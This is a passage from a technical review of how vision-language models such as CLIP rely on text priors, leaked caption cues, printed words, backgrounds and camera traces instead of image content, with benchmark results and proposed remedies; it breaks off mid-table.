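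| Test | Ordinary, final | PRIOR, final | Ordinary, best | PRIOR, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 576.2 | 917.6 | 766.9 | 917.6 |
| MME, reasoning | 207.5 | 220.4 | 223.9 | 274.3 |
| MMStar | 30.9 | 33.3 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| POPE | 68.7 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| MMBench | 38.3 | 40.1 | 38.3 | 40.1 |
| SEEDBench | 36.5 | 45.5 | 43.7 | 45.5 |

The reported average gain partly reflects the ordinary model's decline by the end of training. More than half of the gain comes from the MME perception test, where that model finished far below its peak. When the models' best scores are compared instead, the average gain is about 12%. PRIOR still scores higher on every test, and its steadier training is useful in itself.

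The results depended heavily on the reference model. With a version of Llama that had not been trained on captions, the MME perception score was only 703.4, and the MMBench score fell to 31.4, below ordinary training. This is probably because a general language model assigns low probability to stock caption phrases, which then get too much weight. Simply favouring rare words hardly helped, with an MME perception score of 588.1.

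One weakness of PRIOR is that it gives high weights to unpredictable words even when the image doesn't show what they describe. The sale price of the house would get a high weight, while "green" before "grass" would get a low one even though the picture shows the colour. Weights also tend to be higher at the start of a caption, where there is less text to predict from. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 or 4, which concentrates training further on unpredictable words, made the results worse.

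### Captions matched as unordered sets of words

For a dual encoder, the vocabulary of a caption is often enough to single it out. If just one photograph in a batch shows a horse and some grass, it makes no difference which of them is eating the other. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) to find out whether models use more than the set of words. ARO has over 50,000 cases, of three kinds:

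- In 23,937 relation cases, the model chooses between a true caption and one with the two objects swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".
- In 28,748 attribution cases, the false caption swaps two properties, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door".
- In the order cases, the model has to pick an ordinary caption from five versions, four of which have their words rearranged. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

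CLIP scored close to the 50% chance level on both swapping tasks, choosing the right caption in 62% of attribution cases and averaging 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. Three other models from 2022 scored higher on attribution, from 73% to 88%, but most still did badly on relations. One of them, BLIP, gave an 81% probability to a caption saying that the grass was eating the horse. None of these models is current, but CLIP's training method is still in use.

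Yuksekgonul and colleagues also explained why standard tests had not revealed the problem. They shuffled the words of every caption in two retrieval benchmarks and tested how well models could still find the matching photographs. Most models did only slightly worse than with the original captions. Cutting the photographs into nine patches and rearranging them also had little effect on performance. Contrastive training is a retrieval task too, so a model can do well at it while learning little about word order.

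Their remedy adds hard negatives, which are wrong matches that closely resemble the right one. Each batch includes photographs similar to those already in it, along with a reordered version of each true caption. An encoder that treats a caption as an unordered set of words must give the true and reordered versions the same score, so its loss for matching an image to a caption cannot fall below ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Fine-tuning with these negatives significantly improved performance on relations and attributes.

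### Altered captions that are easy to spot

A model can also get below that limit without learning how words relate to the picture. Grass does not eat horses, so anyone could pick out the false caption without seeing the photograph. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 benchmarks of this general type, including ARO, and found such clues were common.

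They tested whether a text-only language model, Llama 2, could identify the true caption by choosing the more probable one. For a caption $C$ with $l$ tokens, they used two scores:

$$L_{\text{total}}(C)=\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log P(c_i\mid c_{<i}),\qquad L_{\text{average}}(C)=\frac{1}{l}\,L_{\text{total}}(C)$$

The total almost always falls as a caption gets longer, because every extra token adds a negative number. It therefore reflects length as well as plausibility, while the average mainly reflects plausibility. The team also trained small models on web captions alone and fine-tuned some on MS-COCO captions. The table gives accuracy on SugarCREPE, where guessing would score 50%. This benchmark takes its true captions from MS-COCO and uses a language model to write the false ones.

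| Method | Object added | Object replaced | Objects swapped | Average of seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with the image | 77.2% | 90.9% | 61.4% | 72.9% |
| Llama 2, total | 92.0% | 46.3% | 68.7% | 70.9% |
| Llama 2, average per token | 16.3% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 52.5% |
| Caption-only model | 97.5% | 58.2% | 75.2% | 78.8% |
| The same, fine-tuned on MS-COCO | 98.1% | 71.1% | 72.4% | 82.3% |

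When the false caption has an extra object, it is longer, and the total score is usually enough to identify it. The 16.3% in the same column means that the false caption had the higher average in 83.7% of cases, so choosing the caption with the lower average would usually have been correct. Replacing an object leaves fewer clues in the wording, and CLIP was clearly better on those captions than any method that didn't use the image.

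Fine-tuning on MS-COCO helps, which suggests that the human captions have a recognisable style that the machine-written ones lack. A model that learns this style can pick out the human caption regardless of what it describes. Blind methods also beat CLIP on two other benchmarks, by 65.4% to 64.0% on VALSE and 79.2% to 71.6% on VL-Checklist.

SugarCREPE used a grammar model and a common-sense model to filter out false captions that could be identified from their wording alone, but this left clues that other models could detect. The grammar model averaged only 52.7% on the finished benchmark, while two closely related models scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and another language model, Flan-T5, reached 79.5%.

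These clues would have made ARO easier, so they do not explain CLIP's poor results on it. They do support Kwon and colleagues' warning about training with altered captions. A text encoder can learn to place every odd-sounding caption far from all image vectors, which lowers the loss and raises the benchmark score without improving the model's ability to tell who is eating whom.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source and including several of each. They also favour tests in which a model must match two captions to two images. Each caption is then true of one image and false of the other, so the model cannot use its length or plausibility to tell which image it describes. Winoground, a set of 400 cases from 2022, already uses this format.

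### Captions that contain part of the label

Medical images provide a more direct example of models relying on a caption's wording instead of the image. In text-guided segmentation, a model receives an image and a short caption and marks the pixels that belong to a lesion, such as a polyp. Researchers compare the result with a reference mask, the correct outline, using the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match.

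Nataraj, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts*, traced where the captions came from. A typical one for a colonoscopy image reads "one small pink circle polyp, located in right of the image". A model supplied the colour and shape from the image, but a program computed the number, size and location from the reference mask. The program wrote "small" if the lesion covered less than 8% of the image, "medium" from 8% up to 30%, and "large" above that. This rule matches the size word in 2,617 of the 2,633 captions the team checked, and the lesions in the other 16 were very close to a threshold. Models receive such captions during testing too, so their input contains information about the mask they are supposed to predict.

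One can measure this leak without training a segmentation model. Nataraj and colleagues fitted a simple regression that predicted the logarithm of each lesion's area from the words and word pairs in its caption. They then calculated the share of the variation that the predictions explained:

$$R^2=1-\frac{E}{V}$$

$E$ is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and $V$ is the sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average. An $R^2$ of 0 means that the captions are no more useful than that guess, and 1 means perfect prediction. The regression did not use the images, and each prediction was for a caption left out of the fit. $R^2$ was 0.77 for the training captions of Kvasir-SEG, a colonoscopy dataset. It was between 0.54 and 0.77 on six of seven test sets, and 0.24 on the seventh, where the size word barely varied because 58 of the 60 captions used "small".

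To test whether models use the information leaked in captions, the team edited the captions given to a published model, MedCLIPSeg. On the Kvasir-SEG test set, it scored 81.04 with the uninformative caption "a medical image" and 90.15 with the real captions. The size word alone recovered 87.7% of this gain, while deleting only the size word removed 51.8% of it, because other words partly repeat the same information. Changing "polyp" to "rock" did not hurt performance on the colonoscopy images. When the caption wrongly included "large", the model marked much of the surrounding tissue as polyp.

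Chest X-rays gave a similar result. Human annotators wrote those captions, and a phrase naming the affected lung zones accounted for 90.9% of the gain. In breast ultrasound, nearly half of the lesion captions also named the diagnosis, which accounted for part of the gain.

Nataraj and colleagues then retrained the model on edited captions. Models retrained on Kvasir-SEG captions without the size word ignored that word at test time and kept 37.4% of the gain from text. Those retrained with only the size word kept 89.7%, though this figure is less certain because it varied a good deal between training runs.

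Training on captions that gave away size and zone also made the models worse at using the image. When tested with the uninformative caption, models trained without that information beat those trained on the full captions by 2.39 points on colonoscopy, 8.43 on ultrasound and 11.28 on chest X-rays. Models trained on captions taken from the wrong images had never seen the uninformative caption either, yet they beat the full-caption models by 3.14 points on colonoscopy, so unfamiliarity with that caption alone does not explain the gap. Much as with the planted codes in dual encoders, the models learned less about size from the image because the text supplied it.

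The benchmark's size word comes from an exact measurement of the answer. A doctor could reasonably tell a model that a lesion is large, but that would be a rough judgement. The best method that Nataraj and colleagues tested without that measurement estimated the size from the image and scored 74.59 across the colonoscopy sets, compared with 77.23 for the published model with its leaked captions.

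### Exam questions that a model can answer without the image

Medical multiple-choice questions can also reveal the answer, though usually less directly. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,706 questions with images from six datasets and gave 13 configurations of openly available models different parts of each question.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
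| Image, question and answer options | 62.63% |
| Question and answer options | 53.96% |
| Image and answer options | 43.84% |
| Answer options only | 29.71% |

Adding the image to the question and options raised the score by less than nine points. Part of the text-only score is legitimate, since a doctor could also guess many diagnoses from the patient's age and symptoms. Success from the options alone is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues trained a separate program to guess from the options and the name of the dataset, and it scored 57.78% on one dataset where random guessing would score 20%.

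To find out which features of the options helped, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite some of them while keeping the image, the question and the correct answer the same. Three kinds of clue turned out to matter:

- In 306 questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than the others. Evening out the difference lowered accuracy by 6.58 percentage points.
- In 101 questions, only the correct option had a particular kind of wording about place or direction. Removing this clue lowered accuracy by 4.77 points.
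- In another 101, wrong options contained words such as "always" or "never", which often mark a false statement. Rewriting them lowered accuracy by 3.50 points.

Rewriting a wrong option might make a question legitimately harder by making that option more plausible, so the team checked which options the models chose after the length repairs. The models chose the edited options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. This rules out a general increase in confusion, but the edited options may still have become more medically convincing. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled repairs to be medically valid.

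Wang and colleagues also used filtering and repairs to build MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions that are harder to answer without the image. Without it, accuracy fell to 5.21% when models saw the question and options, and to 12.33% when they saw only the options. If the text were uninformative, models should score about as well as random guessing, which would get 20% on one of the three source datasets. A score of 5% suggests that the selection favoured questions whose text leads these models to a wrong answer.

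With all the information, the models averaged 26.59%, slightly below the 28.47% they reached without the question text. In a separate sample of 70 errors, the team attributed 29 to faults in the questions or data and 36 to failures of visual understanding or reasoning. The new set makes guessing from text much less effective, but a low score on it is not a reliable measure of a model's visual ability.

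### Pictures that contradict the expected answer

All of these tests withhold the image or change the text. A more direct test is to show a picture in which the expected answer is wrong. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* with ViLP, a benchmark of 300 questions, each with three images. In one question, the model is told that a soccer ball is typically a sphere, then asked for the shape of the ball in the picture. The three images show a sphere, a cube and a torus (a ring shape).

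Luo and colleagues designed the questions so that the text alone strongly suggests one answer, but an unusual image makes another clearly correct. For a question $Q$, an unusual image $I$, the expected answer $a_{\text{prior}}$ and the correct answer $a_{\text{test}}$, they wanted

$$P(a_{\text{prior}}\mid Q)\ge\delta_1,\quad P(a_{\text{test}}\mid Q,I)\ge\delta_2,\quad P(a_{\text{test}}\mid Q)\le\delta_4,\quad P(a_{\text{prior}}\mid Q,I)\le\delta_4$$

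where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are high thresholds and $\delta_4$ is a low one. A further condition, with its own threshold $\delta_3$, required the image to change the overall distribution of answers substantially. The probabilities refer to what people would expect, and the team used them as a guide instead of calculating them. They made the pictures with image generators, since few photographs of ring-shaped soccer balls exist.

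| | Usual image, with the opening fact | Unusual images, with the fact | Unusual images, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99.67% | 98.33% | 98.67% |
| GPT-4o, no image | 92.33% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| GPT-4o | 91.00% | 66.17% | 56.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.33% | 70.00% | 59.33% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.00% | 35.33% | 41.50% |

Without an image, GPT-4o nearly always gave the expected answer, which confirms that the design worked. With the images, it was right on about two thirds of the unusual ones, so it was clearly using them, but far less reliably than people did. The opening fact misled LLaVA, as intended, but helped GPT-4o. Luo and colleagues suggest that stronger models used it to work out which detail to examine.

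Some low scores on ViLP have little to do with priors. The benchmark requires one-word answers, and LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.67% on the unusual images mainly because 97% of its responses broke this rule.

Luo and colleagues also proposed a training method, Image-DPO, that makes the image matter. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which normally shows a model a good and a bad answer to the same question and trains it to prefer the good one. A multimodal model can often tell the two answers apart by their wording. Image-DPO instead keeps the question and answer fixed and changes the image. The model sees a good image $I_w$ and a spoiled version $I_l$, which the team had blurred, pixelated or edited so that its content changed. The loss is

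$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,[r(I_w)-r(I_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad r(I)=\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid Q,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid Q,I)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer $A$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from an earlier copy of it, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. (Standard DPO uses the logarithms of these ratios.) The loss falls when the model raises the answer's probability for the good image relative to the spoiled one. A model that ignored the image would give the answer the same probability both times, so better guessing from the text cannot produce a difference between the two probabilities.

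Image-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on the unusual images from 29.67% to 34.17%. Ordinary DPO reached 31.34% on similar data and 31% with the same spoiled images, so the change in the loss added about three points. Image-DPO also reduced the share of LLaVA's image descriptions that mentioned absent objects, from 49.1% to 45%. These improvements are small, and the model remained far behind GPT-4o. Cambrian-8B improved more, from 8.67% to 20.83%, but this result is difficult to interpret because the model often broke the one-word rule.

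### Familiar objects with one detail changed

ViLP's questions push the model towards the wrong answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) instead asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", about slightly altered pictures of familiar things. The pictures showed three-legged birds, five-legged dogs, an Adidas logo with four stripes, and flags and game boards with an extra or missing row or stripe. They tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

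All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered version. Yes-or-no questions about optical illusions raised that average, because the models scored 50.87% on them, no better than chance. Accuracy on the other six types averaged about 11%, and was only 2.12% for animal legs.

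The leg-counting errors do not seem to come from poor visual encoding. A simple classifier scored 95.26% on that task using the output of vision encoders, so the necessary information was available before the language model processed the image. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered counting accuracy by a further two to six points, which fits the idea that knowledge from text was interfering.

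Still, text cannot be the only source of the errors. One set of pictures showed invented grids in which the number of marks followed a pattern in every cell but one. No model could have read about these grids, yet 56.02% of the wrong answers gave the number that the pattern predicted. The models also did much better, at 38.14%, when the team removed or changed the background. Familiar surroundings, like familiar wording, can therefore trigger an expected answer.

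As models reasoned for longer, their accuracy rose to around 40% on some of the questions and then declined. Telling them to check their answers or rely only on the image made little difference. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures are hard. Vo and colleagues saw similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4. All of these models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

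### Where the wrong word wins

In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find the point at which a language prior takes over. They gave models an image and a caption with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The image shows the women playing soccer while some men play volleyball, but the text alone suggests volleyball.

The team selected cases in which the model chose the wrong word without the image, then compared those in which it kept that word after seeing the image with those in which it corrected itself. They divided the task into four stages. For each case, they asked simple yes-or-no questions about the first three, and the fourth was filling in the missing word. They present the stages as a way to diagnose errors and do not claim that a model works through them in order. The table gives average accuracy for four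 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

| Stage | Example question | Model kept the wrong word | Model corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the evidence | Is soccer being played in the image? | 81.8% | 91.6% |
| 2. Find the relationship | Are the women playing soccer? | 83.6% | 94.3% |
| 3. Reject the false alternative | Are the women playing volleyball? | 24.1% | 57.8% |

The gap was about 10 points at each of the first two stages and 33.7 at the third. Fang and colleagues conclude that rejecting a misleading alternative is a critical step, and that making a model attend more to the image would not be enough. This is plausible, since the models usually detected the soccer.

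The drop could also come from a tendency to answer yes to any question, because the right answer was always yes in the first two stages and always no in the third. In the example, the third question also asks about the word that the model wrongly filled in. A model that mistakes the women's sport for volleyball will fail both tasks, which makes the large gap less surprising.

Fang and colleagues also measured how strongly the text favoured the wrong word. They compared the probability that the model gave to its text-only answer $\hat w$ with the probability of the correct word $w^{\text{gold}}$, both without the image:

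$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(\hat w\mid\text{text})}{P(\hat w\mid\text{text})+P(w^{\text{gold}}\mid\text{text})}$$

If the model gave volleyball a probability of 0.60 and soccer 0.02, the score would be about 0.97. Across 2,839 items, all five models in this part of the study were less likely to be right when the score was higher. Four of the five were more likely to be right when the caption mentioned more of the relevant visual details.

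A strong prior had much less effect when a model had answered all the questions about the image correctly. In those cases, accuracy on the missing word was 1.8 to 7.8 points lower when $p_{\text{ling}}$ was at least 0.99, but still about 90% or higher for every model. The largest difference rests on only a few errors, ten in 99 cases with a strong prior and one in 43 with a weaker one. In this task, a strong prior therefore seems to interfere mostly while the model is working out what the image shows, and only a little when it chooses the final word.

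In some cases, a small change in wording changed the answer. The team replaced phrases such as "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her", which weakened the prior but preserved the caption's visual content. They kept only rewordings that met these conditions, so the examples show that the effect exists but not how common it is. Fang and colleagues also caution that suppressing language priors may have a drawback, because these priors are a major source of the broad knowledge that a model gets from its language model.

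## Printed text, backgrounds and camera traces in the image

A cue inside a picture helps a dual encoder if it reveals something about the caption. Sometimes the caption repeats the cue, as when a book cover and its caption give the same title. Other cues only correlate with the subject. Most photographs of polar bears contain snow, so snow is evidence for a caption about polar bears even if the caption never mentions it. Camera settings can work this way too, because photographers use longer lenses for football matches than for plots of land. Printed text is the closest natural equivalent of the planted digits, since the same text can appear in both the image and the caption and identify the pair.

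### Words that appear in both the picture and the caption

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on nearly two billion image-text pairs from LAION-2B, a public web collection, and compared the words it found with the captions. Text appeared in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all pairs, the caption repeated at least one word from the image. The team calls these parrot captions. About 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% counting near-matches, which allow for the program sometimes misspelling words.

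Filtering with CLIP probably increased this overlap. LAION's developers used CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption and discarded pairs that scored below 0.28. Lin and colleagues tested what these scores depend on by painting over parts of the images. Images with text had an average score of 0.336. Covering the words that the caption repeated lowered it to 0.299, while covering areas of similar shape elsewhere lowered it only to 0.334. A filter based on CLIP scores therefore favours pairs whose captions repeat text in the image.

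The team then trained new CLIP models on 12 million pairs from the same collection, changing only the choice of images. The table gives results for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| Only images without text | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| Only images with text | 12.9% | 21.8% |

ImageNet is a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Removing images with text improved accuracy on it by almost five points.

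Text in training images does little harm unless the captions repeat it. Training on 3 million images that all contained text, with captions that repeated none of it, gave 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% for a random sample of the same size. Accuracy fell to 3.1% when at least 30% of the words in each caption also appeared in the image. The experiment does not separate two possible explanations for this drop. Learning to read the text may have displaced other learning, as the digits did. These models also had less to learn from, because a caption that only copies a product's name gives little information about what the product looks like.

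Filtering out text also has a drawback. Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, which can answer questions as well as match captions, on 3 million pairs of each kind and then fine-tuned it for several tasks. TextVQA and TextCaps require a model to read words in the picture, while VQAv2 and MS-COCO mostly do not.

| Training images | Questions, VQAv2 | Questions, TextVQA | Finding images, MS-COCO | Finding images, TextCaps |
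|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 71.1% | 15.4% | 48.9% | 56.3% |
| Without text | 71.2% | 13.7% | 50.0% | 31.8% |
| With text | 68.9% | 19.1% | 42.9% | 70.1% |

The image retrieval figures are recall@1. Removing text barely helped on ordinary photographs but nearly halved performance on TextCaps. A general-purpose model needs some of these pairs because it should use printed words when a user asks what a sign says.

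For a larger test, the team removed every image with detected text from LAION-2B, kept the pairs with high scores for caption match and visual appeal, and deleted near-duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on them gave much lower similarity scores when comparing a picture of a word with the word itself, averaging 0.163 compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. It reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, which was trained on about four times as much data, and 45.9% for a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs from another collection. The filtering as a whole made the data more useful, but text removal was only one part of it.

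Classifiers built on CLIP can inherit its reliance on text. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for correct results reached for the wrong reasons. Their method traces the similarity of two images to pairs of regions. For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came partly from a logo in the corner of both. They then trained simple classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, using features from several networks, and added a logo to every test image. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% with CLIP's features, but only from 83.8% to 83.2% with those of an ordinary supervised network. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text brought accuracy with the logo back to 85.0%.

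PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, had the same fault. The similarity between COVID-positive scans came from written annotations. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP was 88.6% accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19 on scans from the more varied of its two data sources.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute such effects more to the training objective than to the data. Training a model to match images to captions rewards reading text in the images, and two networks trained without captions hardly reacted to the truck logo. But CLIP was also trained on different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

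### Backgrounds and the case for CLIP

There is good evidence that CLIP-type models can be more robust than supervised ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) that CLIP does unusually well on altered versions of ImageNet, where models trained on ImageNet lose much of their accuracy. *From What to How* (2025) also found that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, but that CLIP did significantly worse on ambiguous names, such as "crane", and on images with misleading printed text.

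Some of this advantage comes from how people use CLIP. In zero-shot classification, the model compares an image with a short description of each category and picks the closest, without training on the test's own categories, so it can't learn the correlations specific to ImageNet's labels. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured effective robustness, which is roughly how much better a model does under altered conditions than its ordinary accuracy would predict. CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet replaced the text descriptions, even though the image encoder stayed the same. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also found that fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced robustness, and that some zero-shot CLIP models were not robust to begin with.

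Tests based on ImageNet's correlations may also miss those that CLIP learned from the web. Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to find these. They collected animal photographs from the wildlife observation site iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they compared one CLIP model's accuracy across backgrounds and kept the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy if the two differed by more than five percentage points. This gave 7,174 photographs with easy backgrounds and 5,926 with hard ones, covering 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

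Every other CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested also did worse on the hard photographs, which shows that CLIP models share many weaknesses. Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy, but this is weaker evidence that they are more robust, because the team chose the photographs to expose a CLIP model's failures, a bias they acknowledge. Choosing photographs to expose an ImageNet model's failures might reverse the comparison, much as the earlier tests did.

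The background may not cause all of these errors either. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree may be partly hidden. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) concludes that the errors actually come from differences in viewpoint and size and from confusion between similar species. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal from its surroundings, the gaps stayed at around 10% and 6% for two of the CLIP models, so the background cannot be the only cause.

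Pasting the same animals onto different backgrounds avoids this problem. Waterbirds, an older test, does this with land and water scenes. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP:

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Both kinds of bird were harder to recognise on the wrong background, so CLIP does use the background. The average of the four groups is 87.0%, which hides how badly the model does on waterbirds over land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, here 70.1%:

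$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_g\frac{\text{correct answers in group }g}{\text{images in group }g}$$

A low value can have causes other than reliance on the background. A model that calls nearly every bird a landbird would also do badly on waterbirds against any background. The full table helps distinguish these cases, because reliance on the background lowers accuracy for both kinds of bird when the background is mismatched.

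### Traces of the camera and of compression

Some cues are almost invisible to people. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, saves space by discarding fine detail, and a quality setting controls how much. Cameras also leave faint patterns that depend on their sensors and lenses. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether 47 image encoders retain such traces by training linear classifiers on their output vectors. For some CLIP-type encoders, the classifier identified which of six JPEG settings an image had with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Classifiers also identified the camera's maker more accurately than guessing, with 95% of each picture covered so that they could not rely on its subject. Their accuracy was above 20% for all the CLIP-type encoders and above 30% for some, compared with 11% for guessing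 among nine makers.

These traces can interfere with recognition. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with a digital camera, nearly always an older one. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the other one of the same subject. Recall@1 could be almost perfect when the wrong photographs came from a different type of camera than the query, but fall below 85% when they came from the same type. CLIP-type models showed the largest gap. Compression had a similar effect when the right category had different settings from the wrong ones, but caused only a slight loss when the team assigned the settings at random. The harm therefore depends on whether the trace is correlated with the answer.

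Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why encoders learn these traces in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They assigned each ImageNet category one of 22 JPEG settings and applied it to a chosen share of the category's training images, with random settings for the rest. Knowing the setting alone would narrow 1,000 categories to about 45. As the share increased, the network became less accurate on ordinary test images but more accurate on test images compressed the same way as the training set. It also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, which the team had not tied to the categories. This suggests it had learned to attend to fine pixel patterns in general.

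They also looked for natural correlations between caption topics and camera settings in about 40 million LAION images whose files recorded the settings. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). They then drew three training sets of 6.4 million images, one representative (0.255), one with a stronger association (0.396) and one with a weaker association (0.166). CLIP models trained on the set with the strongest association were the most easily distracted by camera type and the least accurate at recognising objects. Models trained on the set with the weakest association recognised objects best and were usually less distracted. A classifier's ability to predict the settings from the vectors did not follow such a clear pattern.

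One remedy is to vary the colours of training images, convert some to greyscale and blur some, which disturbs the traces but leaves the subject recognisable. A second works on a finished encoder by adding a linear layer to its output:

1. A classifier learns to guess each image's JPEG setting from the new layer's output.
2. The layer then changes so that the classifier's guesses become as close to uniform as possible. It also pushes apart images with the same setting, while keeping each vector close to the original.
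3. The two steps alternate, so the classifier keeps looking for traces that remain.

Stojnić and colleagues tested both remedies on a supervised network trained on ordinary ImageNet. In the table, the effect of JPEG is the difference in accuracy between when the right category has the test image's JPEG setting and when the wrong categories have it. The effect of camera type is the corresponding difference in recall@1 on the paired photographs.

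| Remedy | JPEG setting guessed | Object accuracy | Effect of JPEG | Effect of camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 30.7% | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The added layer learned only from JPEG settings but also reduced the effect of camera type. Each remedy lowered this network's ordinary accuracy by about one point, though the layer did not lower the accuracy of the large released encoders, including CLIP. Altering the training images also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, but training with less colour might help with sketches anyway. Ramos and colleagues had already found that such changes greatly reduced JPEG traces in CLIP. However, the changes cannot fully explain why some models retain less JPEG information than others, because SigLIP,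 a related model trained without them, retains less than some other CLIP-type models.

### Model size, data size and data quality

Developers usually improve vision-language models by making them larger or giving them more data. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested whether this also reduces reliance on spurious cues. They ran 194 public models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on ImageNet and two tests scored by worst-group accuracy, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, models classify whether a person's hair is blonde, and gender is the misleading cue because few of the blonde people are men. In UrbanCars, models classify a car as an urban or a country type. Each type appears with an urban or country background and an urban or country object, such as a traffic light or a cow, which makes eight groups.

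The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the models. A value of 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Data size predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but model size hardly did. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the other object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both were misleading. For data size, the correlation was about the same in both cases. Part of the advantage of larger models may come from using context better, which helps only when the context is right.

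These models differ in many ways, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model of each pair scored 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars on average, but this is weak evidence that increasing size lowers accuracy. The 26 pairs come from only 11 sets of models, and accuracy often rose and fell within a set. In one set, it was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model was less accurate than the smallest in all five sets from the SigLIP families, but in only one of the other six. Some of the large swings could also come from a model giving the same answer for most cars.

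The evidence on data quality is mixed too. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered collection, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered web data. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the two groups of models also differ in design. Models trained on DFN-5B, a larger filtered collection, averaged 77.0%. Filtering did not always help on UrbanCars, however. Models trained on DataComp-1B and those trained on its unfiltered counterpart both averaged 62.0%, although the DataComp-1B models did far better on CelebA (81.1% to 52.7%). Models trained on MetaCLIP-400M and MetaCLIP2-2.5B, whose makers balanced them by topic, averaged below 50% on UrbanCars.

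CounterAnimal seems to contradict the audit on scale. Wang and colleagues found that larger models lost less accuracy on the hard photographs and that more data alone did not help. They agree with the audit that better data helps. Their comparison is better controlled because it includes models of the same design. The table converts their accuracies into error rates.

| Image encoder | Training data | Errors, easy photographs | Errors, hard photographs | Gap in points |
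|---|---|---|---|---|
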